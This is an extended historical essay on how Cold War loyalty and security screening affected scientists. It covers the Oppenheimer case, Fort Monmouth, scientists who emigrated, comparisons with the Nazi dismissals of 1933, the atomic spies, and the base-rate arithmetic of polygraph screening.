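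Other members of the 1949 committee had joined Oppenheimer in advising against a crash programme. They included James Conant, then president of Harvard; the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates; and Lee DuBridge, the Caltech president who advised Qian to appeal the following summer. If that advice raised doubts about Oppenheimer, it could do the same for all of them.

The charges about Oppenheimer's associations also worried scientists, partly because officials had known most of the facts for years and had given him a wartime clearance despite them. The Commission cleared him again in 1947 after studying a large file, and a defence official reviewed much the same material before recommending his reappointment as a consultant in 1953. Scientists could no longer assume that passing an investigation settled the matter. The Federation's chapter at the University of Illinois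 predicted that physicists willing to work for the government would soon be accused of having associated with Oppenheimer.

The Commission tried to keep the hydrogen bomb out of its ruling. Strauss, Campbell and Eugene Zuckert wrote in the majority opinion that Oppenheimer had been entitled to his view in the 1949 debate and that they had attached no importance to it. Campbell wrote separately that Oppenheimer's opinions on the subject were not relevant. Murray (1954), in *Concurring Opinion of Commissioner Thomas E. Murray*, was harsher about Oppenheimer than anyone else on the Commission and called him disloyal for disobeying security rules. But he also wrote that the government could not command a citizen's enthusiasm, and warned against creating a "crime of opinion". The one dissenter, the physicist Henry Smyth, voted to restore Oppenheimer's clearance and thought the evidence did not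 support the hydrogen bomb charge at all.

The Atomic Energy Commission's majority based its decision mainly on doubts about Oppenheimer's honesty. It listed six examples of what it considered falsehoods or contradictions, beginning with the story he invented in 1943, and pointed out that lying to a federal officer was a crime. This was a serious objection to a man with access to war plans. Smyth (1954), in *Dissenting Opinion of Henry De Wolf Smyth*, also called the Chevalier episode inexcusable, but he thought one lie, told eleven years earlier and since regretted, should not outweigh everything else. Taken alone, the majority opinion gave other scientists a rule they could follow, which was to tell security officers the truth and stay away from Communists.

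Scientists had some reason to doubt this account. The Commission itself had charged Oppenheimer over the hydrogen bomb in December, and Gray and Morgan had relied on the issue in May. One of the majority's six examples still concerned the 1949 advice. Oppenheimer had not mentioned, in his committee's report, a letter from an absent member who was reluctantly inclined to support the programme. The officials also disagreed about what was wrong with him. The board thought him loyal and unusually discreet with secrets, the majority of the Commission found "fundamental defects" in his character, and Murray found him disloyal. Another scientist could not easily tell from this what would make him lose his own clearance. *Protest by U.S. Scientists* (1954), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, quotes scientists who had already complained that "the risks of politics" now drove the security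 system more than the risk of a leak.

### The Los Alamos petition

The largest protest came from Oppenheimer's old laboratory, Los Alamos. On June 7, after the board's finding but before the Commission's vote, Fred Ribe, a physicist who had finished his doctorate three years earlier, sent a one-page letter to President Eisenhower and the commissioners. According to Jaeggli, an archivist at Los Alamos, Ribe distributed copies to nearly 3,000 mail stops and collected 282 signatures within a day. More than 80% of the Theoretical Division signed. The Federation of American Scientists reported 492 names by June 23, which it said was more than half of the scientific staff, and Jaeggli gives the final total as 494. Another 214 scientists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to the Commission on June 19.

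In their letter, Ribe and the other signers called the board's argument alarming. They feared that the decision would make it "increasingly difficult to obtain adequate scientific talent in our defense laboratories". They probably meant what they said, since they took some risk by criticising the agency that paid for their laboratory and could take away their clearances.

The Commission further damaged trust on June 15 by publishing the hearing transcript, although the board had assured each witness that the Commission would release nothing about the proceedings. The Commission argued that Oppenheimer's lawyers had already given out some of the documents, so publishing the rest was in the public interest. Physicists could now read 992 pages of what their colleagues had said about Oppenheimer and about one another. Many shunned Teller. John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos,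 recalled that hatred at the laboratory was so thick "you could cut it with a knife". Some of the harm to morale therefore came from a quarrel among scientists, which a new security policy could not have repaired.

Strauss wrote to Ribe and the laboratory that the Commission did not want "yes men" and that nobody should slant his advice for fear it might become unpopular. A New Mexico newspaper reported in July that scientists thought the letter "less than candid". Strauss then visited Los Alamos, a trip the local press called "Operation Butter-Up". Scientists there told him angrily that the hearing had created a "very grave morale problem". According to local anecdote, he answered with flattery and charm.

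The petition and the angry meeting are good evidence about morale, because they show what the people involved thought at the time. The petition is weaker evidence about recruitment, because its signers still worked at Los Alamos and were predicting what other scientists would do. They also had a tactical reason to mention recruitment, since officials unsympathetic to Oppenheimer might still worry about a shortage of weapon designers.

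### The suspensions at Fort Monmouth

The Army's laboratories at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, had gone through a larger set of security cases a few months earlier. The Signal Corps, which ran the laboratories, handled military communications and had developed much of the Army's radar. Monmouth Timeline's *Tail Gunner Joe Sets His Sights on Fort Monmouth* recounts that Julius Rosenberg and two other Signal Corps engineers passed thousands of pages of secret documents to the Soviet Union during the Second World War. Rosenberg was executed in June 1953.

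The Army had already suspended several employees as security risks when Senator Joseph McCarthy heard about it that October. According to Time's *Toward a McCarthaginian Peace*, he cut short his honeymoon to hold hearings and said that Rosenberg's spy ring might still exist. On November 13 the Secretary of the Army said the Army had no evidence of espionage.

The Federation of American Scientists sent its own investigators, and its *Sharp Warning on Monmouth by FAS Council* (1953) reported that the Monmouth cases involved about 30 scientists and 11 other employees, none of whom had been charged with espionage or subversion. Most of the charges concerned a slight acquaintance with known or suspected Communists, attendance at a meeting or party, or a relative's or friend's membership of an organisation. By early December none of the 30 scientists had got his original job back. Fourteen were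 still suspended, and the other 16 worked away from classified projects, in an area the staff called the "leper colony". The following spring The Harvard Crimson's *Yale Man Claims Monmouth Case Handled Unfairly* reported that 21 employees were suspended and 24 more were without clearances, and the Army had still not made a final decision on the suspensions.

The 30 were only a little over 2% of the organisation's professional staff, which *Physics in the Signal Corps* (Zahl, 1952) put at about 1,300 scientists and engineers. But they included many senior people. In one of the three main laboratories, the Army had removed seven of the 29 section chiefs. Losing about a quarter of the people who direct the work can slow down many colleagues who have not been accused themselves.

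The Federation of American Scientists and the Army disagreed about whether scientists who were not under investigation were leaving, and neither published figures. The Federation found low morale and cited reports that a high percentage of these scientists planned to look for jobs elsewhere. On December 4 the Army answered that it had no evidence of top scientists seeking other jobs, and that turnover during the inquiry had been "less than normal".

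Both accounts could have been true at the time. McCarthy's hearings had been going for less than two months, which left little time to find a new job and give notice. Suspended employees had not left, so they might not have been counted in the turnover. A scientist who resigned during an investigation could also look guilty, and he would probably have needed a clearance for similar work elsewhere. The Army's statement therefore rules out an immediate wave of resignations, but it is little evidence about the next two years. The Federation's evidence concerned people's plans, and the Federation acknowledged that secrecy made it impossible to estimate the damage to the research. In the spring, John Phelps, a Yale instructor who spent two months studying the cases, still spoke of harm that such a case "may" do.

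The Army was investing in the laboratories. Physics Today's *In the Name of Security* (1954) noted that the Army had broken ground a little over a year earlier on a $22 million technical centre to replace several hundred old buildings. The Army would need scientists to staff the centre, so it had good reason to tell the press that nobody was leaving.

### Did scientists leave or stay away?

The evidence from 1953 and 1954 does not show scientists leaving in large numbers. The Federation of American Scientists collected protests over Oppenheimer that warned of future losses, but it reported no resignations alongside them. Jaeggli mentions none in her history of the Los Alamos petition either. Ribe stayed, rose to lead the laboratory's research on controlled fusion, and became a professor at the University of Washington in 1977. Harold Agnew, another signer, later became the laboratory's director.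 Their careers show that a scientist could protest and stay, but a laboratory is more likely to keep a record of such people than of someone who quietly left for a university job in 1955.

The weapons laboratories kept working after the hearing. Livermore, the second weapons laboratory, opened in California in 1952 and designed the warhead for the Navy's Polaris missile. The first submarine to carry the missile went on patrol in 1960. This would have been very difficult if scientists had refused outright to do weapons work. But the success of the weapons does not show whether the laboratories failed to hire the scientists they most wanted, or how much sooner they might have finished with them.

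Staff numbers would be hard to interpret too, because they depended on money as well as on scientists' willingness. The Federation of American Scientists' *President to Ask Atomic Energy Act Changes by Congress* (1954) reported that Eisenhower's budget put federal research spending at $2,014 million for the coming fiscal year, $113 million (about 5%) less than in the current one. A laboratory with less money may hire fewer people even if plenty of scientists want to work there. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, federal research budgets grew quickly, and laboratories could expand even if many scientists still resented the hearing. A better test would be whether scientists turned down jobs at weapons laboratories more often after 1954 than before, and whether refusals of similar jobs that required no clearance rose as much.

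The clearest examples of scientists staying away in this period involve delay and irritation over clearances, and have little to do with Oppenheimer. The Atomic Energy Commission could not hire even a consultant on general genetics without a full clearance, although the subject involved no secrets. Some able scientists reportedly refused to advise it because they thought the procedure pointless in their field, though they expected to pass. In another case, a scientist and his friends spent two years and a good deal of money on winning his clearance, and by then he no longer wanted the job.

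Scientists could not fully avoid these inquiries by working at a university. By 1954 the Public Health Service was checking FBI files on scientists who led unclassified research with its grants. It did not publish its criteria or give the scientists a chance to answer. Those who disliked investigations might still prefer a university, but its advantage over government work had shrunk.

The hearing could have affected recruitment by turning leading scientists against government work, since younger ones looked to them for guidance. Oppenheimer's opponents believed he had this kind of influence and accused him of using it against the hydrogen bomb. Teller testified that if people like Oppenheimer had given even "moral support" after the war, Los Alamos could have kept at least as many people for the project as it recruited, with great difficulty, in 1949. The laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury,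 thought that Oppenheimer had neither hindered the programme nor recruited for it. But if Teller was right about how much a famous physicist's support mattered, the government took a considerable risk by humiliating Oppenheimer in front of other leading physicists.

John McCloy, the former American High Commissioner in Germany, also warned at the hearing that the United States might "lose the next step in this field" if scientists came to believe they must work under great suspicion. Oppenheimer did not encourage anyone to withdraw. After the Commission ruled against him, he said he knew that the country's scientists would "work faithfully to preserve and strengthen this country".

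The loss of Oppenheimer's own services is easier to establish, although officials disagreed about what they were worth. The Commission's General Manager, Kenneth Nichols, called him "far from being indispensable" and said the Commission had consulted him on only six days in the previous two years. Teller thought the committees on which Oppenheimer had served after the war could have stopped meeting without affecting the people doing the work. Walter Whitman, a member of the General Advisory Committee who had also chaired the Defense Department's research board, disagreed. He credited Oppenheimer with teaching the armed forces that atomic weapons had uses beyond strategic bombing, and considered this advice more productive than any other individual's.

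Nichols's count of six days also left out the scientists who consulted Oppenheimer informally. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes an official who explained that the Commission could not let his contract expire without a ruling, because Los Alamos was still sending him reports on the most intimate details of its weapons work and scientists were still asking his advice about highly classified material. The Commission had to decide whether this could continue, and its ruling cut the scientists off from an adviser they had chosen themselves.

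## Who else left under suspicion or dismissal, and how much did other countries gain?

Qian's case was unusual because he went to a rival state and ran a major weapons programme there. Other scientists left North America under suspicion in the same years, but most of the well-known ones went to countries that were no threat to the United States, or did work abroad that had little military value. The closest comparison is the Chinese students and scientists who went home in the 1950s. They were very important to China, but there is little sign that loyalty investigations drove most of them out.

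### Infeld's return to Poland

Leopold Infeld, a Polish-born physicist who had worked with Einstein at Princeton, taught at the University of Toronto from 1938. He worked on relativity, which gave him no access to atomic secrets, but he publicly supported peace negotiations with the Soviet bloc. When he planned a long stay in Poland in 1950, Canadian newspapers and politicians, including the leader of the opposition, suggested that he might take atomic knowledge with him. The university refused him leave, so he resigned and stayed in Warsaw.

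Poland's ambassador had also been pressing him to return. On a visit in 1949, he drew a huge crowd in Kraków at a university that had refused to let him teach before the war because he was Jewish. A visiting post at Princeton fell through the same year, which added to his restlessness. The accusations may have turned a long visit into a permanent move, but he had other reasons to go.

Infeld helped organise an institute of theoretical physics in Warsaw and trained younger specialists in relativity. Eleven years after he left Canada, Time's *Poland* described him as chairman of the country's Atomic Energy Commission. But Poland never built a bomb, and it gained mainly teaching and pure theory from Infeld. Time also reported that he had given up his Canadian citizenship, though according to other accounts Canada took it from him.

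### The Chinese who went home

About 5,000 Chinese students and scientists were in the United States in 1949, when the Communists took power in China. *Transnational Science during the Cold War* (Wang 2010) estimates that about 4,000 of them stayed. Before 1949, most Chinese students had gone home after their studies, partly because American immigration law made it nearly impossible for them to settle.

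At first the American government wanted stranded Chinese students to go back. When it began large-scale aid to them in the spring of 1949, it made each recipient sign a pledge to return to China and use his training there. That October a State Department official told a conference that both countries would benefit if as many students as possible returned. Officials hoped the students would spread American ideas along with American science.

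Hundreds left the United States for China between late 1949 and the autumn of 1951. Some wanted to help rebuild the country, and many had parents, wives or children there. Wang thinks the outbreak of the Korean War may have hurried some who feared that the two countries would soon cut all contact. Deng Jiaxian finished a doctorate in nuclear physics at Purdue University in 1950, went home the same year and became a leading designer of China's nuclear weapons. His boyhood friend Chen Ning Yang stayed in the United States and shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1957.

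The policy changed in 1951. That September, 21 Chinese students sailed for home on the *President Cleveland*, and when the ship stopped in Honolulu, immigration officers kept nine from reboarding. They handed the nine a letter threatening a fine of $5,000 or up to five years in prison if they tried to leave the country. Many others with training in science, technology, agriculture or medicine soon received a similar letter. Graduates in other subjects could still go, and 314 Chinese without advanced technical skills left while the orders were in force.

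Only 39 of the roughly 150 people under these orders had left by the end of 1955, a few months after the last order ended, according to the Committee on Educational Interchange Policy. The Committee concluded that many had never minded the restriction. It thought some had applied to leave expecting a refusal, so that they could satisfy the authorities in China and stay in America.

That may be true of some, but the Committee was not a neutral observer, since its parent institute had helped the government run the aid programme. The count also stops very early. By 1955 some of these people had spent four years in the United States against their will, long enough to find a good job and change their plans. Others still wanted to leave, and in August 1954 a group of students appealed to Eisenhower to lift the orders, pointing out that their training had involved "no codes of secrecy". The detentions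 probably kept some scientists in the United States for good, but nobody can tell from the 39 departures how many would have left in 1951.

Estimates of the number who went home also vary. Inside Science, a news service of the American Institute of Physics, gives about 1,000 for the 1950s, and *The Hidden Helping Hand* (Li, 2016) gives more than 1,200. *Migrating Minds* (Fu, Jiang and Lan, 2025) gives more than 1,800 for 1949 to 1958, based on a Chinese list of 1,810 names. Elsewhere it describes the list as running to 1965, so some of the difference may come from the dates. The American government paid some or all of the travel costs for about 930 of the roughly 1,300 Chinese students who left between 1948 and 1955.

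China gave many of the returned scientists senior posts. From 1949 to 1956, 129 of them joined the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main research organisation, and 109 of these reached the rank of associate research fellow or above, filling a quarter of all such posts in the academy. Of the 23 scientists who received government medals in 1999 for their part in the nuclear, missile and satellite programmes, Wang counts nine who had returned from America between 1949 and 1957, while Fu and colleagues count ten. Some scientists also brought back equipment. The nuclear physicist Zhao Zhongyao returned with about $50,000 worth of particle accelerator parts, which the FBI had inspected before he left. Chinese physicists used them for some of their earliest research and teaching in high-energy physics.

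China then wasted part of this gain. The returned scientists became targets of political campaigns in the late 1950s, and during the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76 many were accused of being American agents and severely punished. Weapons scientists had some protection, but it was not always enough. The United States kept most of the students and scholars who had been in the country in 1949, and by the end of 1955 more than 600 of them were teaching in American universities.

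### Bohm, Peters and Malina

David Bohm, a former student of Oppenheimer's at Berkeley, was an assistant professor at Princeton when the House Committee on Un-American Activities summoned him in 1949. He refused to answer questions about his own politics or his friends'. Prosecutors charged him with contempt of Congress, and Princeton suspended him. A court acquitted him in 1951, but the university did not renew his contract, and he took a chair at the University of São Paulo in Brazil. Soon after he arrived, American consular officials took his passport and told him he could have it back only to return home. He became a Brazilian citizen so that he could travel.

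In 1952, while he was in Brazil, Bohm published his best-known papers, which offered a version of quantum mechanics in which particles always have definite positions. But he had written them at Princeton, so they are not evidence of what Brazil gained. He moved to Israel in 1955 and to Britain in 1957. In 1959, at Bristol, he and his student Yakir Aharonov predicted that a magnetic field could affect electrons that never passed through it. Experiments later confirmed the prediction. Britain, an American ally, therefore benefited most from his departure, and American physicists could also read the work because it was published openly.

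Bernard Peters, another of Oppenheimer's students, had escaped from Germany after the Nazis imprisoned him at Dachau. In 1949 Oppenheimer told a closed session of the same congressional committee that Peters had been a dangerous radical, and a newspaper in Rochester, New York, where Peters taught, printed the testimony. The University of Rochester kept him on, but in 1951 he moved to the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Bombay, where he studied cosmic rays, the fast particles that reach the Earth from space. In Peters, India gained an experienced experimenter while it was building its physics almost from nothing. He moved to Copenhagen at the end of the 1950s and later directed Denmark's space research institute.

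Frank Malina, Qian's old colleague in the Caltech rocket group, is a less clear case. He had directed the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, but he was uneasy about building missiles and left in 1947 for a job in Paris with UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science. His worst trouble came in 1952, when a US grand jury indicted him for hiding on a government form that he had been a member of the Communist Party. He stayed in France, left UNESCO the following year and became an artist, making pictures with moving parts and electric light. In 1968 he founded *Leonardo*, a journal of art and science. The indictment kept a very experienced rocket engineer out of the United States, but he had already given up rocket engineering and did not resume it for France.

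### Two engineers who had been spies

Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant gave the Soviet Union much more direct help. Both were American electrical engineers who had worked for the Army Signal Corps and belonged to Julius Rosenberg's wartime spy ring. When the FBI began arresting members of the ring in the summer of 1950, Barr disappeared from Paris and Sarant escaped through Mexico. They reached Czechoslovakia and moved to Leningrad in 1956 under false names. There they designed some of the first small Soviet military computers, including one that controlled submarine torpedoes, and helped persuade Nikita Khrushchev to build a centre for microelectronics near Moscow.

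These two should not count as losses caused by vetting. They had chosen the Soviet side years before they fled, and they fled because they were likely to be arrested. A gentler security programme might have let them stay in America longer, but they would still have been spies. Counting them with Bohm and Peters would overstate the harm suspicion did.

### Why the famous cases mislead

A chemist who lost his post, moved to a small college abroad and published little would be hard to find today. Estimates of how much other countries usually gained will therefore be too high if they are based on people like Qian and Bohm.

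The famous cases also leave out people who faced the same pressure and stayed, and without them nobody can tell how much difference the pressure made. Fu and colleagues avoid this problem for one group, Chinese students who earned American doctorates in science or engineering between 1945 and 1958. They identified 1,165 of these students from a catalogue of dissertations and checked the names against lists of people who had returned. They found that 345, about 30%, had gone back, 313 of them after 1949.

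They then tested possible reasons to leave America (push factors) against attractions in China (pull factors). The strongest influence they found was a pull factor, the Association of Chinese Scientific Workers. Underground members of the Chinese Communist Party had founded it in 1949 to bring scientists home, though many of the association's ordinary members did not know this. Within a year it had more than 700 members in 32 branches. It held seminars and social events and sent out a bulletin with news from China and letters from people who had returned.

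Fu and colleagues followed each graduate year by year, comparing universities near large branches with those near small ones or none, before, during and after the association's active period. Each extra member nearby raised a graduate's chance of returning in a given year by about 0.3 percentage points. An average branch of about 28 members therefore raised it by about 8 points, compared with an average chance of 5.7% across the whole sample. Members in the graduate's own field had far more influence than those in other fields, which suggests that scientists listened to colleagues whose judgement they could assess.

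Students who already wanted to go home might have been more likely to join the association, which would exaggerate its effect. To correct for this, the researchers used each university's distance from the 13 earliest branches to predict membership, since distance should not depend on what students there already wanted. The estimated effect rose to between 0.4 and 0.6 points per member. But distance predicted later membership only weakly, so these larger estimates are less reliable than the original one.

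The researchers found no clear effect of loyalty investigations on whether graduates returned home. In their fullest model, an investigation of someone at a graduate's university by the House Committee on Un-American Activities raised the estimated chance of returning by only 0.2 percentage points. But the margin of error is wide enough to include a rise of nearly 3 points, about half the average rate. The method also compares universities with each other in the same year, so it would miss any fear that affected Chinese students everywhere. And from 1951, frightened chemists could not go home because the government would not let them.

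So the study is good evidence that China recruited scientists successfully, but it does not prove that American suspicion had no effect. American pressure also closed down China's best recruiting network. The association dissolved itself in September 1950, days after Congress passed the McCarran Act, which immigration officials used against Qian. Its influence had disappeared by the time the second large group of scientists went home in 1955 and 1956.

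### What Germany lost in 1933

The best measurements of what a country loses when it removes scientists come from Nazi Germany. On April 7, 1933, the government passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service, which covered most university professors. It forced out officials who were "not of Aryan descent", and a single Jewish grandparent was enough. It also allowed the government to dismiss anyone whose past politics cast doubt on their support for the national state. This second rule resembled a loyalty test, but most of the scholars who lost their posts were Jewish or of Jewish descent, and the government was not looking for people who might leak secrets. It exempted long-serving officials and front-line veterans at first, but after 1935 it removed most of those who remained.

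Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, cites an early count of 1,111 dismissals in 1933 and 1934, about 15% of all university researchers. In mathematics, 41 professors (18.3%) were dismissed, including John von Neumann and Richard Courant, two of the world's leading mathematicians. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some departments lost none.

This unevenness makes the dismissals useful to economists. Departments usually lose good people because something else is already going wrong, such as a shortage of money, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. In 1933 a department's losses depended on how many Jewish or politically unwelcome people it had hired. Waldinger could therefore compare students in departments that lost staff with students in those that did not, before and after the law.

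He followed everyone who earned a doctorate in mathematics at a German university from 1923 to 1938, and measured each department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors. When quality fell by one standard deviation, a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal fell by 13 percentage points, and the chance of ever becoming a full professor fell by 10. Students also received about six fewer citations over their careers, compared with an average of about 11. Some of these careers lasted into the 1980s, so the law was still affecting German mathematics decades after the government that passed it had fallen.

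Colleagues who kept their jobs seem to have been affected much less. In *Peer effects in science* (2012), Waldinger used records of physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938 and found no evidence that losing good departmental colleagues made scientists less productive. This is surprising, since scientists often say how much they depend on colleagues in their department. But those who stayed could still read journals and write to specialists elsewhere, and their closest collaborators may have worked in other cities.

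The departments nevertheless declined, because they hired weaker scientists afterwards. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of universities during the war. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the loss persisted. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Dismissing star scientists did the most damage, because they attracted other good scientists.

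When a security programme removes a leading scientist, the harm may therefore appear years later, among people who were never investigated. Colleagues who stay may keep working normally, so managers who look only at current output may conclude that they have lost only one person. Teller made a similar point about Los Alamos when he testified that Oppenheimer's support would have helped it recruit. The German results may not fully apply to a weapons laboratory, which has attractions that a mathematics department lacks, including large budgets and machines that exist nowhere else.

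### What the United States gained

A country that receives scientists can benefit in a similar way, through the people who follow them. Moser, Voena and Waldinger studied this in chemists because chemists patent many of their discoveries. They left out physicists because much of the émigrés' work in physics was secret and rarely led to patents, so their study does not cover the refugees' best-known contribution, their work on the atomic bomb.

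German and Austrian universities had 535 chemistry professors and lecturers in the early 1930s. The Nazis dismissed 93 of them, and 26 went on to work in the United States. In *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) sorted American patents from 1920 to 1970 into 166 technical fields in which German or Austrian academic chemists had patents. The émigrés had patented in 60 of these fields, and other German chemists in the remaining 106. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% more in the émigrés' fields than in the other 106.

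The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. To test this, Moser and colleagues used the fields in which all the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when none of them could have been planning for the American market. In a 2013 draft of the study, this method gave a larger increase of 71%, probably because the émigrés could not freely choose the best fields or jobs. Britain often took the most prominent chemists first, and some American employers would not hire Jews. But the estimated effect fell most when the researchers allowed for each field's growth before 1933, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

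The extra patents came mainly from inventors new to these fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 fields before. Few belonged to the émigrés. Only 13 of the 26 held any American patents, and together they had 157 in fifty years. American inventors already working in these fields did not become more productive. Scientists who worked with the émigrés, and later those scientists' own collaborators, kept patenting in the same areas into the 1950s and beyond. A country that recruits a senior scientist may therefore gain a group of younger ones too, provided it has enough laboratories and students for the senior scientist to work with.

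A receiving country does not always gain so much. Moser and colleagues cite a study by Borjas and Doran, which found that American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States, possibly because the two groups competed for the same jobs and journal pages. Chemistry in the 1930s had more room to grow. China in the 1950s had very few specialists for the returning scientists to displace, but it also had fewer laboratories and trained assistants than the German chemists had found in America.

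### Why the German figures are an upper limit

American loyalty programmes were much milder than the Nazi dismissals and did less damage. Germany removed about 15% of its university researchers in two years. The Atomic Energy Commission refused or lost less than 1% of the people investigated up to the end of 1950, and even the Fort Monmouth cases covered only about 2% of the professional staff. An American who lost his clearance could often still teach or do unclassified research, as Qian did for five years. The dismissed Germans lost all access to university work, and nearly all had to leave the country to survive.

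The Germans also had more help in moving. Academics in Britain and the United States set up organisations in 1933 to find them jobs. The American government withheld passports from some scientists it distrusted and ordered others not to leave, which limited what other countries could gain from them.

This upper limit applies to the total damage from removing people. The loss per person could still be as great as in Germany if those removed are leading scientists, like the section chiefs at Fort Monmouth. The German figures also do not limit the damage from a chilling effect, because a programme that dismisses very few people may still frighten many others away from secret work, and Waldinger's comparisons between departments were not designed to count scientists who avoided the whole profession.

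## Did the screening catch spies, and could it have done less harm?

The officials who investigated scientists had good reason to worry about spies. During the war the Soviet Union obtained detailed designs of the atomic bomb from people inside Los Alamos. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, discovered this only in the late summer of 1945. But loyalty boards did not find those spies, who were caught by methods that depended much less on anyone's politics.

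### What the spies passed to Moscow

Klaus Fuchs probably gave the Soviet Union the most information. He had been a Communist in Germany before he fled to Britain in 1933, and he joined the British atomic project in 1941. He volunteered to help the Soviet Union in 1942, according to the British National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*, though Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes a Soviet file that dates his recruitment to August 1941. He went to the United States with a British team in 1943 and later worked at Los Alamos. According to *Klaus Fuchs*, an account by the British security service MI5, he passed technical details of the bomb's design to his Soviet contact in New York and Santa Fe. He kept spying after the war, when he led theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre.

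Theodore Hall, the youngest physicist at Los Alamos, was 19 when he decided to give secrets to the Soviet Union, as the historian Alex Wellerstein notes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog. According to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic spies*, Hall reported on the laboratory's main designs, including the plutonium bomb, in which explosives crush a ball of metal until a chain reaction starts. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant and machinist there, understood much less physics, but he sketched the moulds for those explosives and gave the information to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Fuchs's reports confirmed those of Hall and Greenglass, which mattered because Soviet officials had to consider that any one source might be giving them false information.

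Espionage is usually estimated to have saved the Soviet Union about two years in building its first atomic bomb. The Federation of American Scientists cited this figure in 1994 for the spying scientists as a group, while History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* gives two years as a conservative figure for Fuchs alone. Neither source explains the calculation, and nobody can observe how fast Soviet physicists would have worked without help. But MI5 describes the first Soviet bomb as effectively a copy of the American one, so two years is believable. Without espionage, the first Soviet test might have come in 1951, during the Korean War, instead of August 1949.

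### How investigators found them

In 1949 American codebreakers identified Fuchs through Venona, a secret project to decrypt Soviet intelligence cables, although according to Spyscape's *Spycatcher* the cables suggested that he might have handed over information only once. The British National Archives catalogue records that the investigation itself produced no evidence of his espionage. MI5 interviewed him until he confessed, and his conviction rested on the confession alone. *What's the Context?* (2020), a British government history post, gives his sentence as 14 years.

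Fuchs's confession led the FBI to his American courier, Harry Gold, and Gold led it to Greenglass, who testified against the Rosenbergs. The cables also exposed Hall, but he did not confess, and the government, which wanted to keep Venona secret, never charged him. The public learned about him only after the decrypts came out in the mid-1990s, Pruitt writes in a History.com article.

A Soviet cable was evidence that somebody had handed over a secret, and it might mention a trip or a relative that narrowed the suspects to a few people, whereas loyalty boards mostly had evidence about what a person had read, joined or believed, which could fit thousands. But codebreakers read the cables too late to protect the secrets of the bomb. Fuchs had been spying for about seven years before anyone identified him, and only a refusal to clear him in 1941 or 1943 would have kept the secrets from him.

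### Would political screening have stopped them?

Soviet officers looked for recruits among Communists and their sympathisers. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, describes how this worked at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley. In October 1942 a leading West Coast Communist advised a party member employed there to stay in his job and learn about the secret work. The employee and others passed information to party members, who took it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. Brown's *The Viennese Connection* links two atomic spies in Britain, Alan Nunn May and Engelbert Broda, to a network of young Austrian Communists.

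A rule that excluded everyone with such ties would therefore have made Soviet recruitment much harder. It would have kept out Fuchs, if officials had applied it to him, and probably Greenglass, who had belonged to the Young Communist League. In 1945 the Army dismissed Rosenberg from his Signal Corps job for Communist Party membership, without knowing that he ran a spy ring.

British officials would have stopped Fuchs if they had read his file more strictly. They hesitated over his clearance in 1941 and then gave it. In 1944 an MI5 officer thought it undesirable to tell the Americans about his politics. After the war MI5 reviewed the old allegations of Communist activity and found nothing incriminating, although another officer, Michael Serpell, had objected in 1946 that Fuchs's political silence in Britain did not make him less dangerous. Even a strict check might not have stopped Hall, who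 was 19 and had had little time to acquire a political record.

The same rule would also have excluded Oppenheimer, because of his family and his past donations. In 1943 an official could not have told from the two men's associations that Fuchs was the spy. Excluding both would have kept out the Soviet Union's best source, but also the director of the American bomb laboratory.

Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass had all left Los Alamos by the time Truman signed his loyalty order in March 1947, so the loyalty boards can hardly be blamed for not finding them there. The boards may have discouraged later spies from applying for secret work, or Soviet intelligence officers from relying on Communist Party members. This benefit is as hard to measure as the chilling effect on loyal scientists, because people who never applied left no files.

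### The arithmetic of rare offenders

Spies are so rare that most people who fail even a fairly accurate screening test will be innocent. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, demonstrated this in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) with the polygraph, a machine that records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. The Department of Energy was using it to screen employees, including those at the nuclear weapons laboratories. The Council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test more accurate than the evidence gave reason to expect. An examiner can set the test to fail people on fairly weak signs of deception or only on strong ones.

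| | Set to catch most spies | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Spies among those who fail | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20 |

On the first setting, the test catches 80% of the spies and wrongly fails 16% of everyone else. With 10 spies and 9,990 loyal employees, 8 spies and 1,598 loyal employees would fail. Someone who fails therefore has about a 0.5% chance of being a spy. That is five times the chance before the test, but a manager who dismissed everyone who failed would lose about 200 loyal employees for each spy removed.

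The stricter threshold spares nearly all the innocent people but misses most of the spies. The first setting would catch six more spies and flag 1,559 more innocent people, or about 260 for each extra spy. To catch eight spies while flagging only eight innocent people, the test would need a false-positive rate below one in a thousand, compared with about 160 in a thousand on the first setting.

Doctors often accept a weak screening test because they can follow it with a better one. The National Research Council found no better test to follow the polygraph. It advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. It thought testing might still deter some spies and prompt some confessions, but warned that agencies could lose skilled people who were wrongly suspected or feared they would be. It also warned that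 trust in the polygraph could make managers careless about other precautions, even though eight of the ten spies would pass at the stricter threshold.

The errors may also affect some groups more than others. The Council cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups can show the same responses as people who are lying. A foreign-born scientist who knows that examiners distrust his country could respond this way. The Department of Energy later cut the number of employees covered by its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

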